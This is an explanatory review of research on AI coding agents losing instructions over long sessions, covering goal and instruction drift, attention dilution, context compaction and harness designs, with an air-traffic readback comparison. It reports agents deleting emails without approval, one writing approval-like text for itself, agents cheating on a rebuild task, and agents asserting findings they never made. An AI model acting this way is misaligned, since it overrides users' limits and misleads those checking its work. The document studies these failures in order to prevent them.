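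An agent may also have a legitimate reason not to follow an explicit message. When the system prompt called for profit and a user message right after it called for low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, whereas Gemini models and the standard Sonnet mostly followed the user. Developers often want a system prompt to outrank a user, so an agent that rejects an update may be working as designed. The user still needs to know that the agent rejected it, and anyone testing uptake should first check that the sender has the authority to change the instructions.

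In all of these portfolios, holdings from old decisions remain until the agent sells them. Menon and colleagues found much better recovery in a second simulation, in which the agent orders an emergency room queue, first by medical need and later by insurance status. They suggest this is because the task is simpler. Another reason may be that patients leave the queue, so the results of the old rule disappear without the agent having to correct them.

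### Distance and imitation

A model that can name its current goal might keep acting on the previous one because the instruction lies tens of thousands of tokens back (a token is a word or part of a word) and has lost influence. It might also be continuing the pattern set by its own earlier actions, which fill most of the context by then. In an ordinary long run, the distance to the instruction and the number of earlier actions grow together, so Arike and colleagues used two altered histories to try to separate their effects.

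In the first, they replaced the whole profit-seeking phase with one user message of the same length, made up of a single repeated token. The system prompt was just as far away, but the history contained no examples of the agent seeking profit. Drift was much lower than in the original runs, except for Haiku's failure to sell. In the second, they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. An agent that imitated this history would produce more nonsense instead of trading and get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of these examples and tended to be higher in the models that had drifted most in the original experiment.

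The first result is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the drift in this simulation. The second is weaker because it shows models copying the form of their earlier replies, and an agent that starts producing gibberish isn't still pursuing an old goal. Most of the correlations with the original drift weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. Distance could still matter in other tasks, since attention to early text can weaken as the context grows.

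The takeover experiments are further evidence of imitation. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the profit goal for 30 steps of their own, despite repeated messages urging them to care about the environment. But when they took over a history of about the same length in which GPT-4o mini had given in to such messages, their own trades generally made the drift worse. They also inherited the wrong portfolio, which complicates the comparison but doesn't by itself explain why their new purchases departed from the profit goal.

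Huang and colleagues tested three cumulative measures on five of their coding systems: a notice that something had changed, a fresh look at the current state, and removal of the conversation from before the change. Removing the old conversation brought the largest gain in four of the five. Together, the measures added 6 to 9 points, but the systems still scored only 11% to 18%. Larger token budgets helped little beyond a certain point. These results support GitHub's advice to abort and start again after a big revision, provided the new run begins with an accurate account of the work already done. Starting again is less attractive for a small exception such as the billing folder, because the old conversation may contain other instructions that still apply.

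### Changes made directly in the files

A user can also change the work without giving an instruction. After asking the agent to leave the billing folder alone, the user might restore the six converted files by hand. The agent's context still contains the files as the agent last read them, with no sign that they have changed. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports changes attributed to the user in 59% of the sessions in the SWE-chat dataset, so users commonly work in the same files as their agents.

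Tan and colleagues tested nine models on 200 software repairs. When an agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user changed a few lines there, up to three times per run. The edits were deliberately wrong, and the repair could succeed only if the agent dealt with them. On average, the share of completed repairs fell by 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3%, GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, and Qwen3-Coder-480B from 57.2% to 40.7%. Small edits that helped with the repair made almost no difference on average, so the presence of someone else's code did not by itself cause the drop.

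In these runs the user announced each edit in a message. A smaller test on four models, with one run per task, made the edits without announcing them. GPT-5.5 lost 1.0 point, Qwen 3.7 Max 2.5, GLM 5.1 4.0 and MiniMax M2.7 9.5. Three of the four models did slightly worse when the user announced the edits.

The content of the messages probably explains this. The simulated user was confident and mistaken, and by the third message insisted that the agent stop reverting the edit. To complete the repair, the agent had to overrule the user. Tan and colleagues examined 526 runs in which the model failed with the edits but had solved the same task without them. In 63.3% of these runs, the agent had kept the user's faulty code. The benchmark correctly counts these as failed repairs, but an agent that keeps code because its user told it to has taken up the instruction. The figure is therefore weak evidence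 of how often agents overlook a change.

Huang and colleagues report a clearer example of a lost edit. While GPT-5.6 Sol was repairing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, a collaborator added a function to the shared code. The agent evidently noticed the change, because it used the function at first, but it then deleted the function while finishing the repair. All 39 original tests passed because none checked for the function, which hadn't existed when the task began.

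## How instructions lose influence as a session grows

In instruction drift, the agent stops following a rule that is still in its context, so compaction can't explain it. The agent may drift partly because it imitates its earlier actions, as in Arike and colleagues' simulated fund. Researchers have also looked for a cause in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on its context.

### Attention and dilution

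Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. For each token, a transformer computes a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*, and it predicts the next token from the latest hidden state. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into that hidden state. The model gives each earlier token a score for its relevance to the current position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. In every layer of the model, many units called *heads* do this in parallel, each with its own scores.

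Because the attention weights add up to 1, each new token takes some weight away from the others, an effect called *dilution*. If a head gave every token the same weight, a 100-token instruction would get 5% of the attention in a 2,000-token context and 0.1% in a 100,000-token context.

In a real model, attention scores depend on the content of the tokens, so attention isn't uniform. The weights grow exponentially with the scores, so a modest difference in score can outweigh a large amount of text. To keep its 5% share at 100,000 tokens, each token of the instruction would need about 53 times the weight of an ordinary token, which takes a score advantage of only about 4. A head could produce that advantage if something at the current step, such as the path `billing/invoices.py`, matched the instruction well. The 0.1% therefore doesn't estimate how likely the agent is to follow the rule.

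### Eight rounds of conversation

The early evidence of drift comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a chatbot their own system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To measure adherence at a given round, they went back to it, replaced the partner's message with a test question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?"), and had a short program estimate how likely the answer was to be in French. They wrote 100 system prompts, each with a test question and a scoring program, and averaged the scores over 200 conversations.

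LLaMA2-chat-70B's adherence to its system prompt fell significantly within eight rounds of conversation, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. The chatbot even began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues then tracked the share of attention that a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to its system prompt. In the attention head they plotted, the share stayed roughly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the model had spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the share would have declined smoothly with each new token, so the growing number of tokens alone doesn't explain the pattern. Their *attention-decay* hypothesis is that the loss of attention contributes to the drift, but they acknowledge that they have only shown the two occurring together.

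### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how a prompt's influence fades inside the model. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same text, and compared the hidden states along that text, where any difference had to come from the prompts. After t tokens of shared text, the difference was roughly proportional to t^−α, with α between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers of trained models. If α is 0.6, the difference at the 1,000th token is about a tenth of what it was at the 20th.

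The theorem starts from dilution. If the prompt has P tokens and all attention scores lie between −B and B, then

share of attention on the prompt ≤ P × e^(2B) / (P + t)

With uniform attention, B can be 0 and the share is exactly P / (P + t), which gives the 5% above for P = 100 and t = 1,900. Later tokens can also pick up information about the prompt and pass it on, which Xiang calls *relay*. The proof shows that relay adds only logarithmic factors, so in the long run the difference between the hidden states shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, apart from those factors.

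The proof assumes a common design in which each layer normalises its input and every head covers the whole context. It also requires the scores to stay within fixed limits and the hidden states to stay away from zero, which Xiang checked on sample texts but didn't prove in general. The main limitation is the exponential term, because scores can vary widely after training. In the early layers of Pythia-160m, a very small research model, they vary so much that the bound for a 100-token prompt would be uninformative until the text was about a billion tokens long. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that an agent will lose an instruction within a session.

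To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the scores of the prompt tokens as the text grew, by just enough to cancel the 1/t shrinkage under uniform attention. This lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25 in the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m. An equally strong boost to a later stretch of text, used as a placebo, lowered it only to 0.53. When Xiang tuned the boost for each head separately, the fading stopped, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by at least 140%.

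The placebo comparison is good evidence that extra attention to a prompt preserves its influence. It is weaker evidence that dilution caused the loss of influence, because a large enough boost in attention might also offset a loss with another cause. The shared text came from Wikipedia and was unrelated to the prompts, so the prompts were of little use to the models. A rule that is still relevant to the task may lose influence more slowly.

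Xiang found that attention weights are a poor guide to the strength of an instruction. The weight on a prompt leaves out everything that reaches the current step by relay, which made up roughly half of the late difference in the trained model's deeper layers. Trained models also put a lot of weight on the first token and on delimiters, which carry no information specific to the prompt. This is a problem for the attention-decay hypothesis too, because Li and colleagues' plots show only weights.

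A prompt's influence can also survive in the text the model writes. When the models wrote freely, a simple classifier could still tell the prompt's language from the output after 512 tokens with over 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, though finer details of the prompt had disappeared. Each French sentence makes another French sentence more likely, so an instruction to write in French partly sustains itself. An instruction to stay out of a folder isn't reinforced this way, because an agent that obeys it may write nothing about the folder for hours. Prohibitions may therefore be more likely to lose influence than rules about style, though Xiang didn't compare the two.

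A milder boost did help models follow an instruction. When a Qwen model with 500 million parameters had a system prompt to answer only in French and 2,048 tokens to write, the boost raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. With a larger Qwen model, 25 of 32 eight-turn conversations (78%) stayed in French throughout without a boost, and 29 (91%) did with the best one. A constant boost of the same average strength did about as well, so the benefit came from extra attention to the instruction and not from the correction for length. In long single outputs, boosting also made the larger model drift into talking about the instruction itself in 56–69% of cases, up from 19%.

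### Adherence over dozens of turns

Newer models drift as well. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested 11 models in 1,400 simulated 50-turn conversations. They took the rules from real chat logs ("Don't use any pronouns" is one), and another model judged whether each reply followed them. With a single rule from the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three, it fell by 38%. When the user started with one rule and added two more along the way, it fell by 63%, partly because three rules are harder to follow than one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11, lost no more than 12% with a single rule and 40% with added ones.

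*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests models with EvolIF, a benchmark in which a simulated user switches between topics, adds, changes and removes rules, and ends the conversation only after three failed replies in a row. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and followed every current rule in 14.1 of them. Mistral Large 3, which ranked last of the ten models, lasted 7.9 turns and followed every current rule in 3.9.

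After a failed turn, GPT-5 got the next one right only 29% of the time, and the other models did worse. An overseer who catches one lapse should expect more, though some of these repeated failures may just come from rules that are hard for the model to follow. EvolIF doesn't separate the effect of drift from that of the conversation's growing complexity. Conversations ended most often around turns 4–5 and 11–12, which Jia and colleagues attribute to that complexity. The test's design partly explains the earlier peak, since no conversation can end before the third turn.

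Unclear wording can also look like drift. In their portfolio simulation, Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did not fully adhere to its goal under a vaguer system prompt, but adhered consistently once the prompt stated that the budget included the stocks it already held.

### Evidence that drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They compared each model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the standard for behaviour consistent with the goal. Calling the difference at turn t D(t), they fitted

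D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

If b is negative, a large difference tends to shrink at the next turn, and the difference stops changing on average when it reaches −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B in a writing task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so this level was 20.4. All the fitted values of b were negative. In simulated customer-service conversations, where the models played the customer, the difference also stayed within a fairly narrow band from early turns to late ones.

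These results are evidence against steady decay, at least over the eight to ten turns that the experiments cover. They don't show that anything pulls a model back to its goal, because random variation around a fixed level would also give a b of about −1. A stable level can also be low. Without reminders, the simulated customers averaged below 3 out of 5 for fit with their assigned goal and character.

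*ContextEcho* (2026) found something similar in long coding sessions with agents, which are closer to the date-library job. It measured *persona drift*, a change in the model's manner, at ten evenly spaced points in each session. The drift was already present at the first point and declined slightly after that. It varied widely between recent models, with Claude Opus 5 drifting most, GPT-6 hardly at all and Claude Fable 5.1 in between. If adherence to rules follows the same pattern, most of the loss comes early and a very long session adds little to it. But persona drift may not predict adherence, because a model can change its manner and still follow an instruction to stay out of the billing folder.

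Drift may also level off once the instruction has little effect left. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed chatbots with assigned personas over 100 turns. Sarcastic ones became less hostile, cold ones became warmer, and both moved toward the model's default manner.

These findings are compatible with the declines over 50 turns in SEQUOR if adherence drops at first and then levels off at a point that depends on the model and the rule. But they rule out a general law that adherence keeps falling in proportion to session length.

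### The timing and content of reminders

A reminder repeats the instruction close to the current step. Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer-service conversations, which reduced the average difference from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12%. In the writing task, the estimated stable level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version, although the paper describes a consistent reduction.

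A larger experiment by Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, varied both when a reminder came and what it contained. In each of 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, one of four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6) played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about the school day. After every four turns, all four models rated the symptoms the student showed, from 0 to 54. Scores started at 26 to 28 in every condition.

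| Reminder | Timing | Reduction in rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences pointing to the persona | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two sentences pointing to the persona | When scores had shifted | 27% | 10.6 |
| The full persona description | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| The full persona description | When scores had shifted | 38% | 12.9 |
| New instruction about the behaviours that had changed | When scores had shifted | 87% | 18.9 |

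Sending reminders in response to signs of drift had no clear overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, typically four or five per conversation compared with three. Leins and colleagues point out that a drift-based trigger can respond only after the drift has become large.

The content of the reminder mattered more. The most successful reminder came from a separate model, which compared the latest ratings with the early ones and wrote a short instruction about whatever had changed. Some of the 87% is probably due to this model using the same ratings that measured the outcome. Still, the approach makes sense for a coding agent. After the agent has run a formatter over the whole repository, "exclude `billing/` from the formatter" is likely to be more useful than repeating the original rule.

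Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. Average scores held roughly steady over the intervals with a scheduled reminder and fell by about five points over the others, although these include the steep decline at the start. A harness could instead place the rule near the end of every request, which this experiment didn't test.

Without reminders, the scores were still falling at turn 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that this differs from the stable levels in Dongre's experiments partly because the goal keeps coming up in a customer-service conversation, whereas the friend's messages never restated the persona. An agent working through the shipping folder is more like the student, because the files it opens don't mention the billing rule.

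### What a late update has to survive

Suppose the user's message about the billing folder arrives when the context already holds 50,000 tokens. Attention heads in real models often give more weight to recent text, so the new message probably has an advantage at first over the original task description, which is much further back. Under uniform attention it would have no such advantage, because a token's share would depend only on the total number of tokens. As the session grows, the new message's influence can weaken just as the original instruction's could.

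Canaverde and colleagues tested this in chat by having the user replace the rule every five or ten turns. Each replacement brought accuracy back to about its first-turn level, but accuracy then often declined faster than it had under the original rule. Simple dilution predicts a slower decline for later rules. By the time the context reaches 100,000 tokens, a message that arrived at 50,000 has lost half of its share, while one that arrived at 2,000 has lost 98%. The old rules and the replies that followed them may compete with the new rule because they are still in the context. An update to a coding agent may follow the same course, but this is an inference, since none of these experiments tracked one through the rest of a long run.

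A check immediately after the change tests the update when its influence is probably strongest. In *Rhea*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a user told a chatbot to begin every reply with the letter "o". The chatbot did so in its next answer and then stopped. Having the model restate the rule later doesn't confirm that it is following the rule either. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) has a separate measure, "knows-but-violates", for runs in which a model restates its constraints accurately but breaks them.

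Even without drift, passing one check would be weak evidence that an agent will keep following the rule. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking the rule at each diagnostic action will pass a single check 99% of the time, but it has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once over 100 such actions. With drift, the risk is higher at later actions than at the one the user checked. The user can only find out whether the rule still holds at 150,000 tokens by checking a diagnostic action from that part of the run.

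## What is lost when an agent's history is summarised

Instruction drift leaves the words of a rule in the context, whereas compaction can remove them.

### From the trigger to the next action

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition that triggers compaction as

ℓ(H) ≥ α × L_max

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L_max is the model's context limit and α is a set share of it. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and an α of 0.8, the harness compacts at about 102,000 tokens, often in the middle of a job.

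The harness then sends the model the history with a request to summarise it. Wang and colleagues tested two such prompts. Anthropic's is a request for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", with no mention of constraints. The other comes from Pi, an open-source harness for coding agents, and OpenClaw uses it too. Pi's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, under which the model may write "(none)".

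Summaries stay short even when the history is long. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026), four open-weight models summarised texts of 2,000 to 96,000 tokens. The longest input was 48 times the length of the shortest, but its summaries were only about three times as long. Asking for a "very detailed" summary barely changed this.

Next, the harness replaces the old messages with the summary. In the date-library job, it might look like this (the example is invented):

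> **Goal:** Replace date library A with library B across the repository.
> **Constraints and preferences:** Keep all function names. Run the tests after each folder.
> **Done:** `shipping/`, `accounts/`, six files in `billing/`.
> **Next steps:** Convert the remaining files that import library A, then update the documentation.

This summary omits the instruction to leave the billing folder alone, although everything in it is true and its constraints section isn't empty. Without that instruction, "the remaining files" includes the rest of the folder. The summary also lists the six converted files as finished work, although the user may want the agent to restore them.

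When the agent resumes, it has to work out from the summary what it was doing and what it had already established. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied one coding session in which the agent had chosen a way to solve its task but hadn't yet built anything. They restarted the session repeatedly from just before its first compaction. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, and in 13 of 35 runs after Pi's default summary.

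The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which Pi doesn't show to the summariser. Of the 35 summaries, 26 stated flatly that the approach was impossible, though the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents then treated this verdict as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed. The wrong verdict didn't clearly predict which runs lost the plan, because several agents looked at the code again and rejected it. A summary can therefore introduce false claims as well as omit information, though we can't tell from a single session how often this happens.

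### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues built a controlled version of Yue's inbox incident. They gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens). The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool required no approval, so only the model's compliance protected the emails. A scripted user kept telling the agent to continue and never approved a deletion.

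When the history reached 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it using Pi's prompt. The agent then received the summary and a message such as "Keep going." The researchers made 20 runs up to the summary and continued each one five times, with a different message each time, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted no emails before the summary, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after the summary, it deleted emails in 13 sessions.

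The 100 sessions share 20 histories and 20 summaries, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate runs would be. No group continued with the full history, so it is unclear whether some agents would have started deleting emails anyway. Comparing sessions by whether their summary kept the rule is more informative. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summary didn't (37%). In the other 47 sessions without the rule, the agent deleted nothing, so a user couldn't conclude from an intact inbox that the rule was still in force.

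Restating the rule restores its wording, but the model still has to apply it. This rule is conditional, so the agent has to judge whether the user has given permission. In one failure, the agent itself wrote a statement that resembled approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight emails.

The rest of the summary may have contributed. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary had changed the task from "suggest deletions" to deleting promotional and spam emails. If the summary gives deletion as the goal, the agent can take "Keep going" as permission to delete, and a restated rule then conflicts with both the goal and the message. Restating the original task along with the rule might work better, but the experiment didn't test that. A harness that blocked the delete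 tool until the user approved would have prevented all 13 failures.

### What makes a rule more likely to survive

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 *side constraints*, rules about how to do a task that leave its goal unchanged, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They planted each in 50 long histories from each of three datasets: ordinary chats, sessions with tools, and web research. Another model judged whether the rule was still in the compacted text, and it agreed with a human on all 50 sampled cases.

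On average, 17% of the rules survived across 24 combinations of method and dataset, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. Six of the 24 come from two methods that don't write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, and both lost practically every rule. Without them the mean is 23%. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest model tested, averaged 50%. With Pi's prompt it kept 98% of the rules in the research sessions but 7% in the chats, each of which the researchers had combined from well over a hundred separate conversations. Because the results vary so much, the 17% average is a poor guide to the risk in any particular product.

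Rules near the end of the history survived more often. When gpt-oss summarised the tool sessions with Pi's prompt, it kept 36% of the rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. (The paper's main text describes this dataset as an exception to the pattern, but these figures from its appendix fit it.) The paper suggests that later rules survive more often because they are closer to the request to summarise, which comes right after the history. Shortening the histories from 100,000 to 50,000 tokens raised retention of the earliest rules from 36% to 59% and left retention of the latest almost unchanged, which supports this explanation. At 10,000 tokens, retention in the tool sessions reached about 90%.

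A change sent late in a session should therefore have a good chance of surviving the next compaction. But it then becomes part of the summary at the start of the new context, so it will be among the oldest text at the following compaction.

Repeating a rule in the chats raised retention quickly over the first ten mentions, but retention levelled off at around 30. In the tool sessions, calling a rule "an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22% for gpt-oss with Anthropic's prompt. Telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss in the chats, and from 3% to 38% for a Qwen model.

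### Effective retention

A rule can be in the summary without influencing the agent, and an agent without the rule can do the right thing by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore also gave a model a two-option question after each history, with one option that complied with the rule and one that broke it. They defined effective retention as

ER = (C_summary − C_none) / (C_added − C_none)

C_summary is the share of compliant answers with the compacted history, C_none is the share with a full history that never contained the rule, and C_added is the share with the rule placed after the summary. A score of 0 means the rule had no effect after compaction, and a score of 1 means it worked as well as a newly stated rule.

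For gpt-oss with Pi's prompt in the tool sessions, the three shares were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so ER is 14.6 / 52.3, or about 0.28. But even with the complete history, including the rule, only 65.1% of the model's answers were compliant, which would score 0.36 on the same scale. In this test, most of the shortfall compared with a fresh statement of the rule existed before compaction, probably because the rule was so far back.

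A more realistic test of six of the rules let the model write freely and call tools. Compliance was 73% with the full history and 32% after compaction, compared with 28% when the rule had never been present. On the two-option questions for the same six rules, compliance fell less, from 66% to 49%. Multiple-choice questions may understate how much compaction changes what an agent does.

### Repeated compactions

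A long run may be compacted dozens of times, with each summary written from the one before. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked three rules through such runs. Their agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. The rules, given in the first message, were not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. The summary prompt included a request for "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

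On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Once a rule had been dropped, nothing restored it. Part of the increase may come from a changing mix of models, because the GPT models summarised their history far more often than Claude and also lost more rules. Across all its summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Codex omitted all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Opus never omitted all three.

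This barely showed in the agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, Opus and GPT-5.4 did about as well when the harness compacted early and often as when it compacted late. An agent can recover the goal and its progress by rereading its files, but not these rules, which existed only in the context.

It is less clear that losing the rules made the agents cheat. According to the paper's main text, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules couldn't have started it. The appendix supports this for Opus, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 cheating runs, but not for GPT-5.4 (1 of 11) or Codex (0 of 10). In 15 of the 21 cheating runs by the two GPT models, the agent first broke a rule after a summary that had left it out. But the GPT summaries left out most rules most of the time, so one would expect roughly that many runs even if the omissions had no effect.

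Salle and colleagues also found that, between one compaction and the next, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. There were only 26 violations in total, so chance could easily explain the difference. The inbox experiment is better evidence that missing rules matter, because when the researchers put the rule back, the number of sessions with deletions fell by more than half.

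### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat dataset. They used a language model to extract 269 instructions that were still in force before a compaction, then used a separate call to the same model to judge whether the next summary preserved them. By this measure, 81% survived. With a second model, the figure was about 75%.

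The average doesn't show how much the loss rate differed between kinds of instruction. The summaries lost 6% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, such as a warning that should appear under some condition. They lost 36% of process instructions, such as to pause for review between phases, and 37% of exclusions, such as "Don't touch the billing folder".

| Study | Instructions | Summaries by | Share kept |
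|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Planted rules | Open-weight models | 0–36% |
| Wang and colleagues | Planted rules | GPT-5.4-mini | 7–98% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rules found in GitHub issues | Open-weight models | 21–29% |
| Salle and colleagues | Process instructions and exclusions | Claude Code | 63–64% |
| Salle and colleagues | Feature requirements | Claude Code | 94% |

Feature requirements make up more than a third of the 269 instructions. They are part of the task, so a summary that describes the task will usually include them. The definition of a side constraint excludes them, so the 17% figure doesn't cover them.

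Even the process instructions and exclusions survived more often than most of the planted rules. The models in Claude Code are probably better summarisers than the small open-weight ones. A user's instructions in a real session also concern the work at hand, while a planted rule about metric units may be unrelated to the history around it. The planted rules were all in the first message, the worst position, whereas real users give instructions throughout a session. The judge of the real sessions also accepted an instruction that the summary "clearly implies", while the judge of the planted rules required an explicit statement. The two studies used different summarisers and datasets, so their results can't show how much each difference contributes.

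### Keeping the rules outside the summary

Summarisers lose rules even when told to keep them, so Wang and colleagues tried storing the rules separately. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives, along with the agent's previous message and the current list of rules. If the user has given an instruction that should last, this *extractor* adds a one-sentence version to the list. At each compaction, the harness appends the whole list to the summary.

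The list captured 90% to 95% of the planted rules, depending on the dataset. It captured rules about actions, such as those that protect an inbox, least often, at 88%. Compliant answers to the two-option questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

These results may not carry over to changes made during a task. By default, the planted rules began with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognise. The extractor is instructed to skip instructions for the current task and to discard uncertain cases. The billing rule applies to the current task and perhaps only until tonight's release, so the extractor might well skip it. The reported results also don't include the rules from GitHub issues, which have more natural wording.

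Withdrawn instructions are a bigger problem, because the published design describes how the extractor adds a rule but not how it revises or removes one. Suppose the other team finishes its release and the user writes, "Billing is free now, go ahead." The old rule is still on the list, and every compaction will bring it back. The new permission may not count as a lasting instruction, so it could disappear with the old messages.

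Card C3 in the harness catalogue by Joshi takes a different approach and restores text from its source. After any number of compactions, the next request to the model must contain three things:

- the standing rules, which the harness reads again from the files that hold them;
- the user's typed messages, word for word, up to a size limit;
- facts the harness has measured, such as which files have changed, which tasks are open and which commands are failing.

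The card's test uses a summariser scripted to lose information. The tester applies it three times and checks after each pass that the rules match the file, the messages are verbatim and the facts are present. All three parts passed tests in Crewroom, but the later self-assessment didn't check the matching item.

Reloading the rule file won't restore the billing instruction, because the user typed it into the chat. Including the user's messages verbatim should restore it if they fit, but one large paste can use up the whole allowance, and a harness may drop the oldest messages first. Joshi also found that a decision the user makes by clicking an option can get lost, because the harness stores it as a tool result and not as a typed message. The extractor would miss it for the same reason. A rule file can also be out of date. If it requires the full test suite before every commit and the user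 has since waived that in the chat, reloading the file restores the old requirement. The model therefore also needs the later message and the order in which the two instructions were given.

Woolford and Suzuki provide some evidence that keeping text verbatim helps. Their compaction method preserves all user messages and everything the agent wrote outside its reasoning. With this method, the agent stuck to its plan in 24 of 35 runs, compared with 13 with the default summary. The method also lets the agent look up its old reasoning, but a version without that feature still did better than the alternatives.

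### What to compare at each compaction

A useful comparison needs a list of the instructions in force just before the compaction, in the user's own words. The text to compare it with is the full request that the harness sends next, since the summary alone doesn't include rules that the harness reloads or appends. For the date-library job, the comparison would cover four things:

- **Instructions in force.** Each should still be there with its scope and conditions. "Be careful with billing" is no substitute for "Don't touch the billing folder."
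- **Revised and withdrawn instructions.** The old version shouldn't have come back, and an instruction to skip the documentation should still cancel the original request for it.
- **Permissions and findings.** Any approval or conclusion in the new text should have a basis in the old history.
- **Unfinished repairs.** If the agent still has to restore the six billing files, the new text shouldn't list them as done.

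The list has to come from the user's messages, not the previous summary. If the second compaction drops the billing rule, the second and third summaries will both lack it, so comparing them won't reveal the omission.

If one compaction preserves an instruction, the next may also fail to. Cim and colleagues had each model summarise the same text ten times, and the summaries differed in length and content, generally more for longer texts. They didn't measure whether instructions survived, but a rule included in one summary could easily be missing from another.

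If the rule is missing, the user can send it again before the agent's next action. An agent can still break a rule that is present, as happened in the 13 inbox sessions where the agent had the rule and deleted emails. The first diagnostic action after a compaction therefore needs checking even when the comparison shows no problem.

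## Readback between pilots and air traffic controllers

Comparing summaries with the original messages takes time, so people who send an instruction often just ask the receiver to repeat it. Pilots routinely repeat controllers' instructions. The repetition is called a *readback*, and the controller's check of it is called the *hearback*. Researchers have used control facilities' recordings of radio traffic to count how often each one fails.

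### One change of altitude

*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) gives a sample exchange with the control centre in Reykjavik. The pilot of Lufthansa 400 asks for flight level 380, roughly 38,000 feet. The controller instead issues a *clearance* to climb to flight level 370. The pilot reads back "climb three eight zero", the level the crew had requested. The controller notices the difference, says "correction" and repeats the call sign and the level. The pilot answers "three seven zero", which matches the clearance.

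The crew still has to carry out the instruction. On an airliner, one of the pilots usually turns a knob on the autopilot panel to set the new level, and the autopilot climbs to that level and holds it. The controller can follow the climb on radar, but an aircraft that climbs through 370 may already be too close to another one by the time the display shows it. The hearback comes sooner, within seconds of the clearance. International rules therefore require pilots to read back the safety-related parts of an instruction, and controllers to correct any mistake, as Helmke and colleagues explain.

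### How the exchange can fail

A controller may miss a wrong readback. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) describes a departure in which the controller gave a heading of 135 and then cleared the aircraft for takeoff on runway 12. The pilot mixed up the runway and the heading, and read back "Cleared for takeoff, heading one two zero". The controller didn't react, and later had to correct the aircraft's course. Controllers normally give the runway first, and the unusual order may have confused both the pilot and the controller.

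Pilots make similar mistakes when they hear what they expect. One controller told a crew on approach to change to runway 16 left, pausing clearly before the words "change runway", but the pilot read back 16 right. Lufthansa 400's pilot made the same kind of error, reading back the level the crew had asked for instead of the one the controller gave. A controller who expects a correct readback can also mishear a wrong one.

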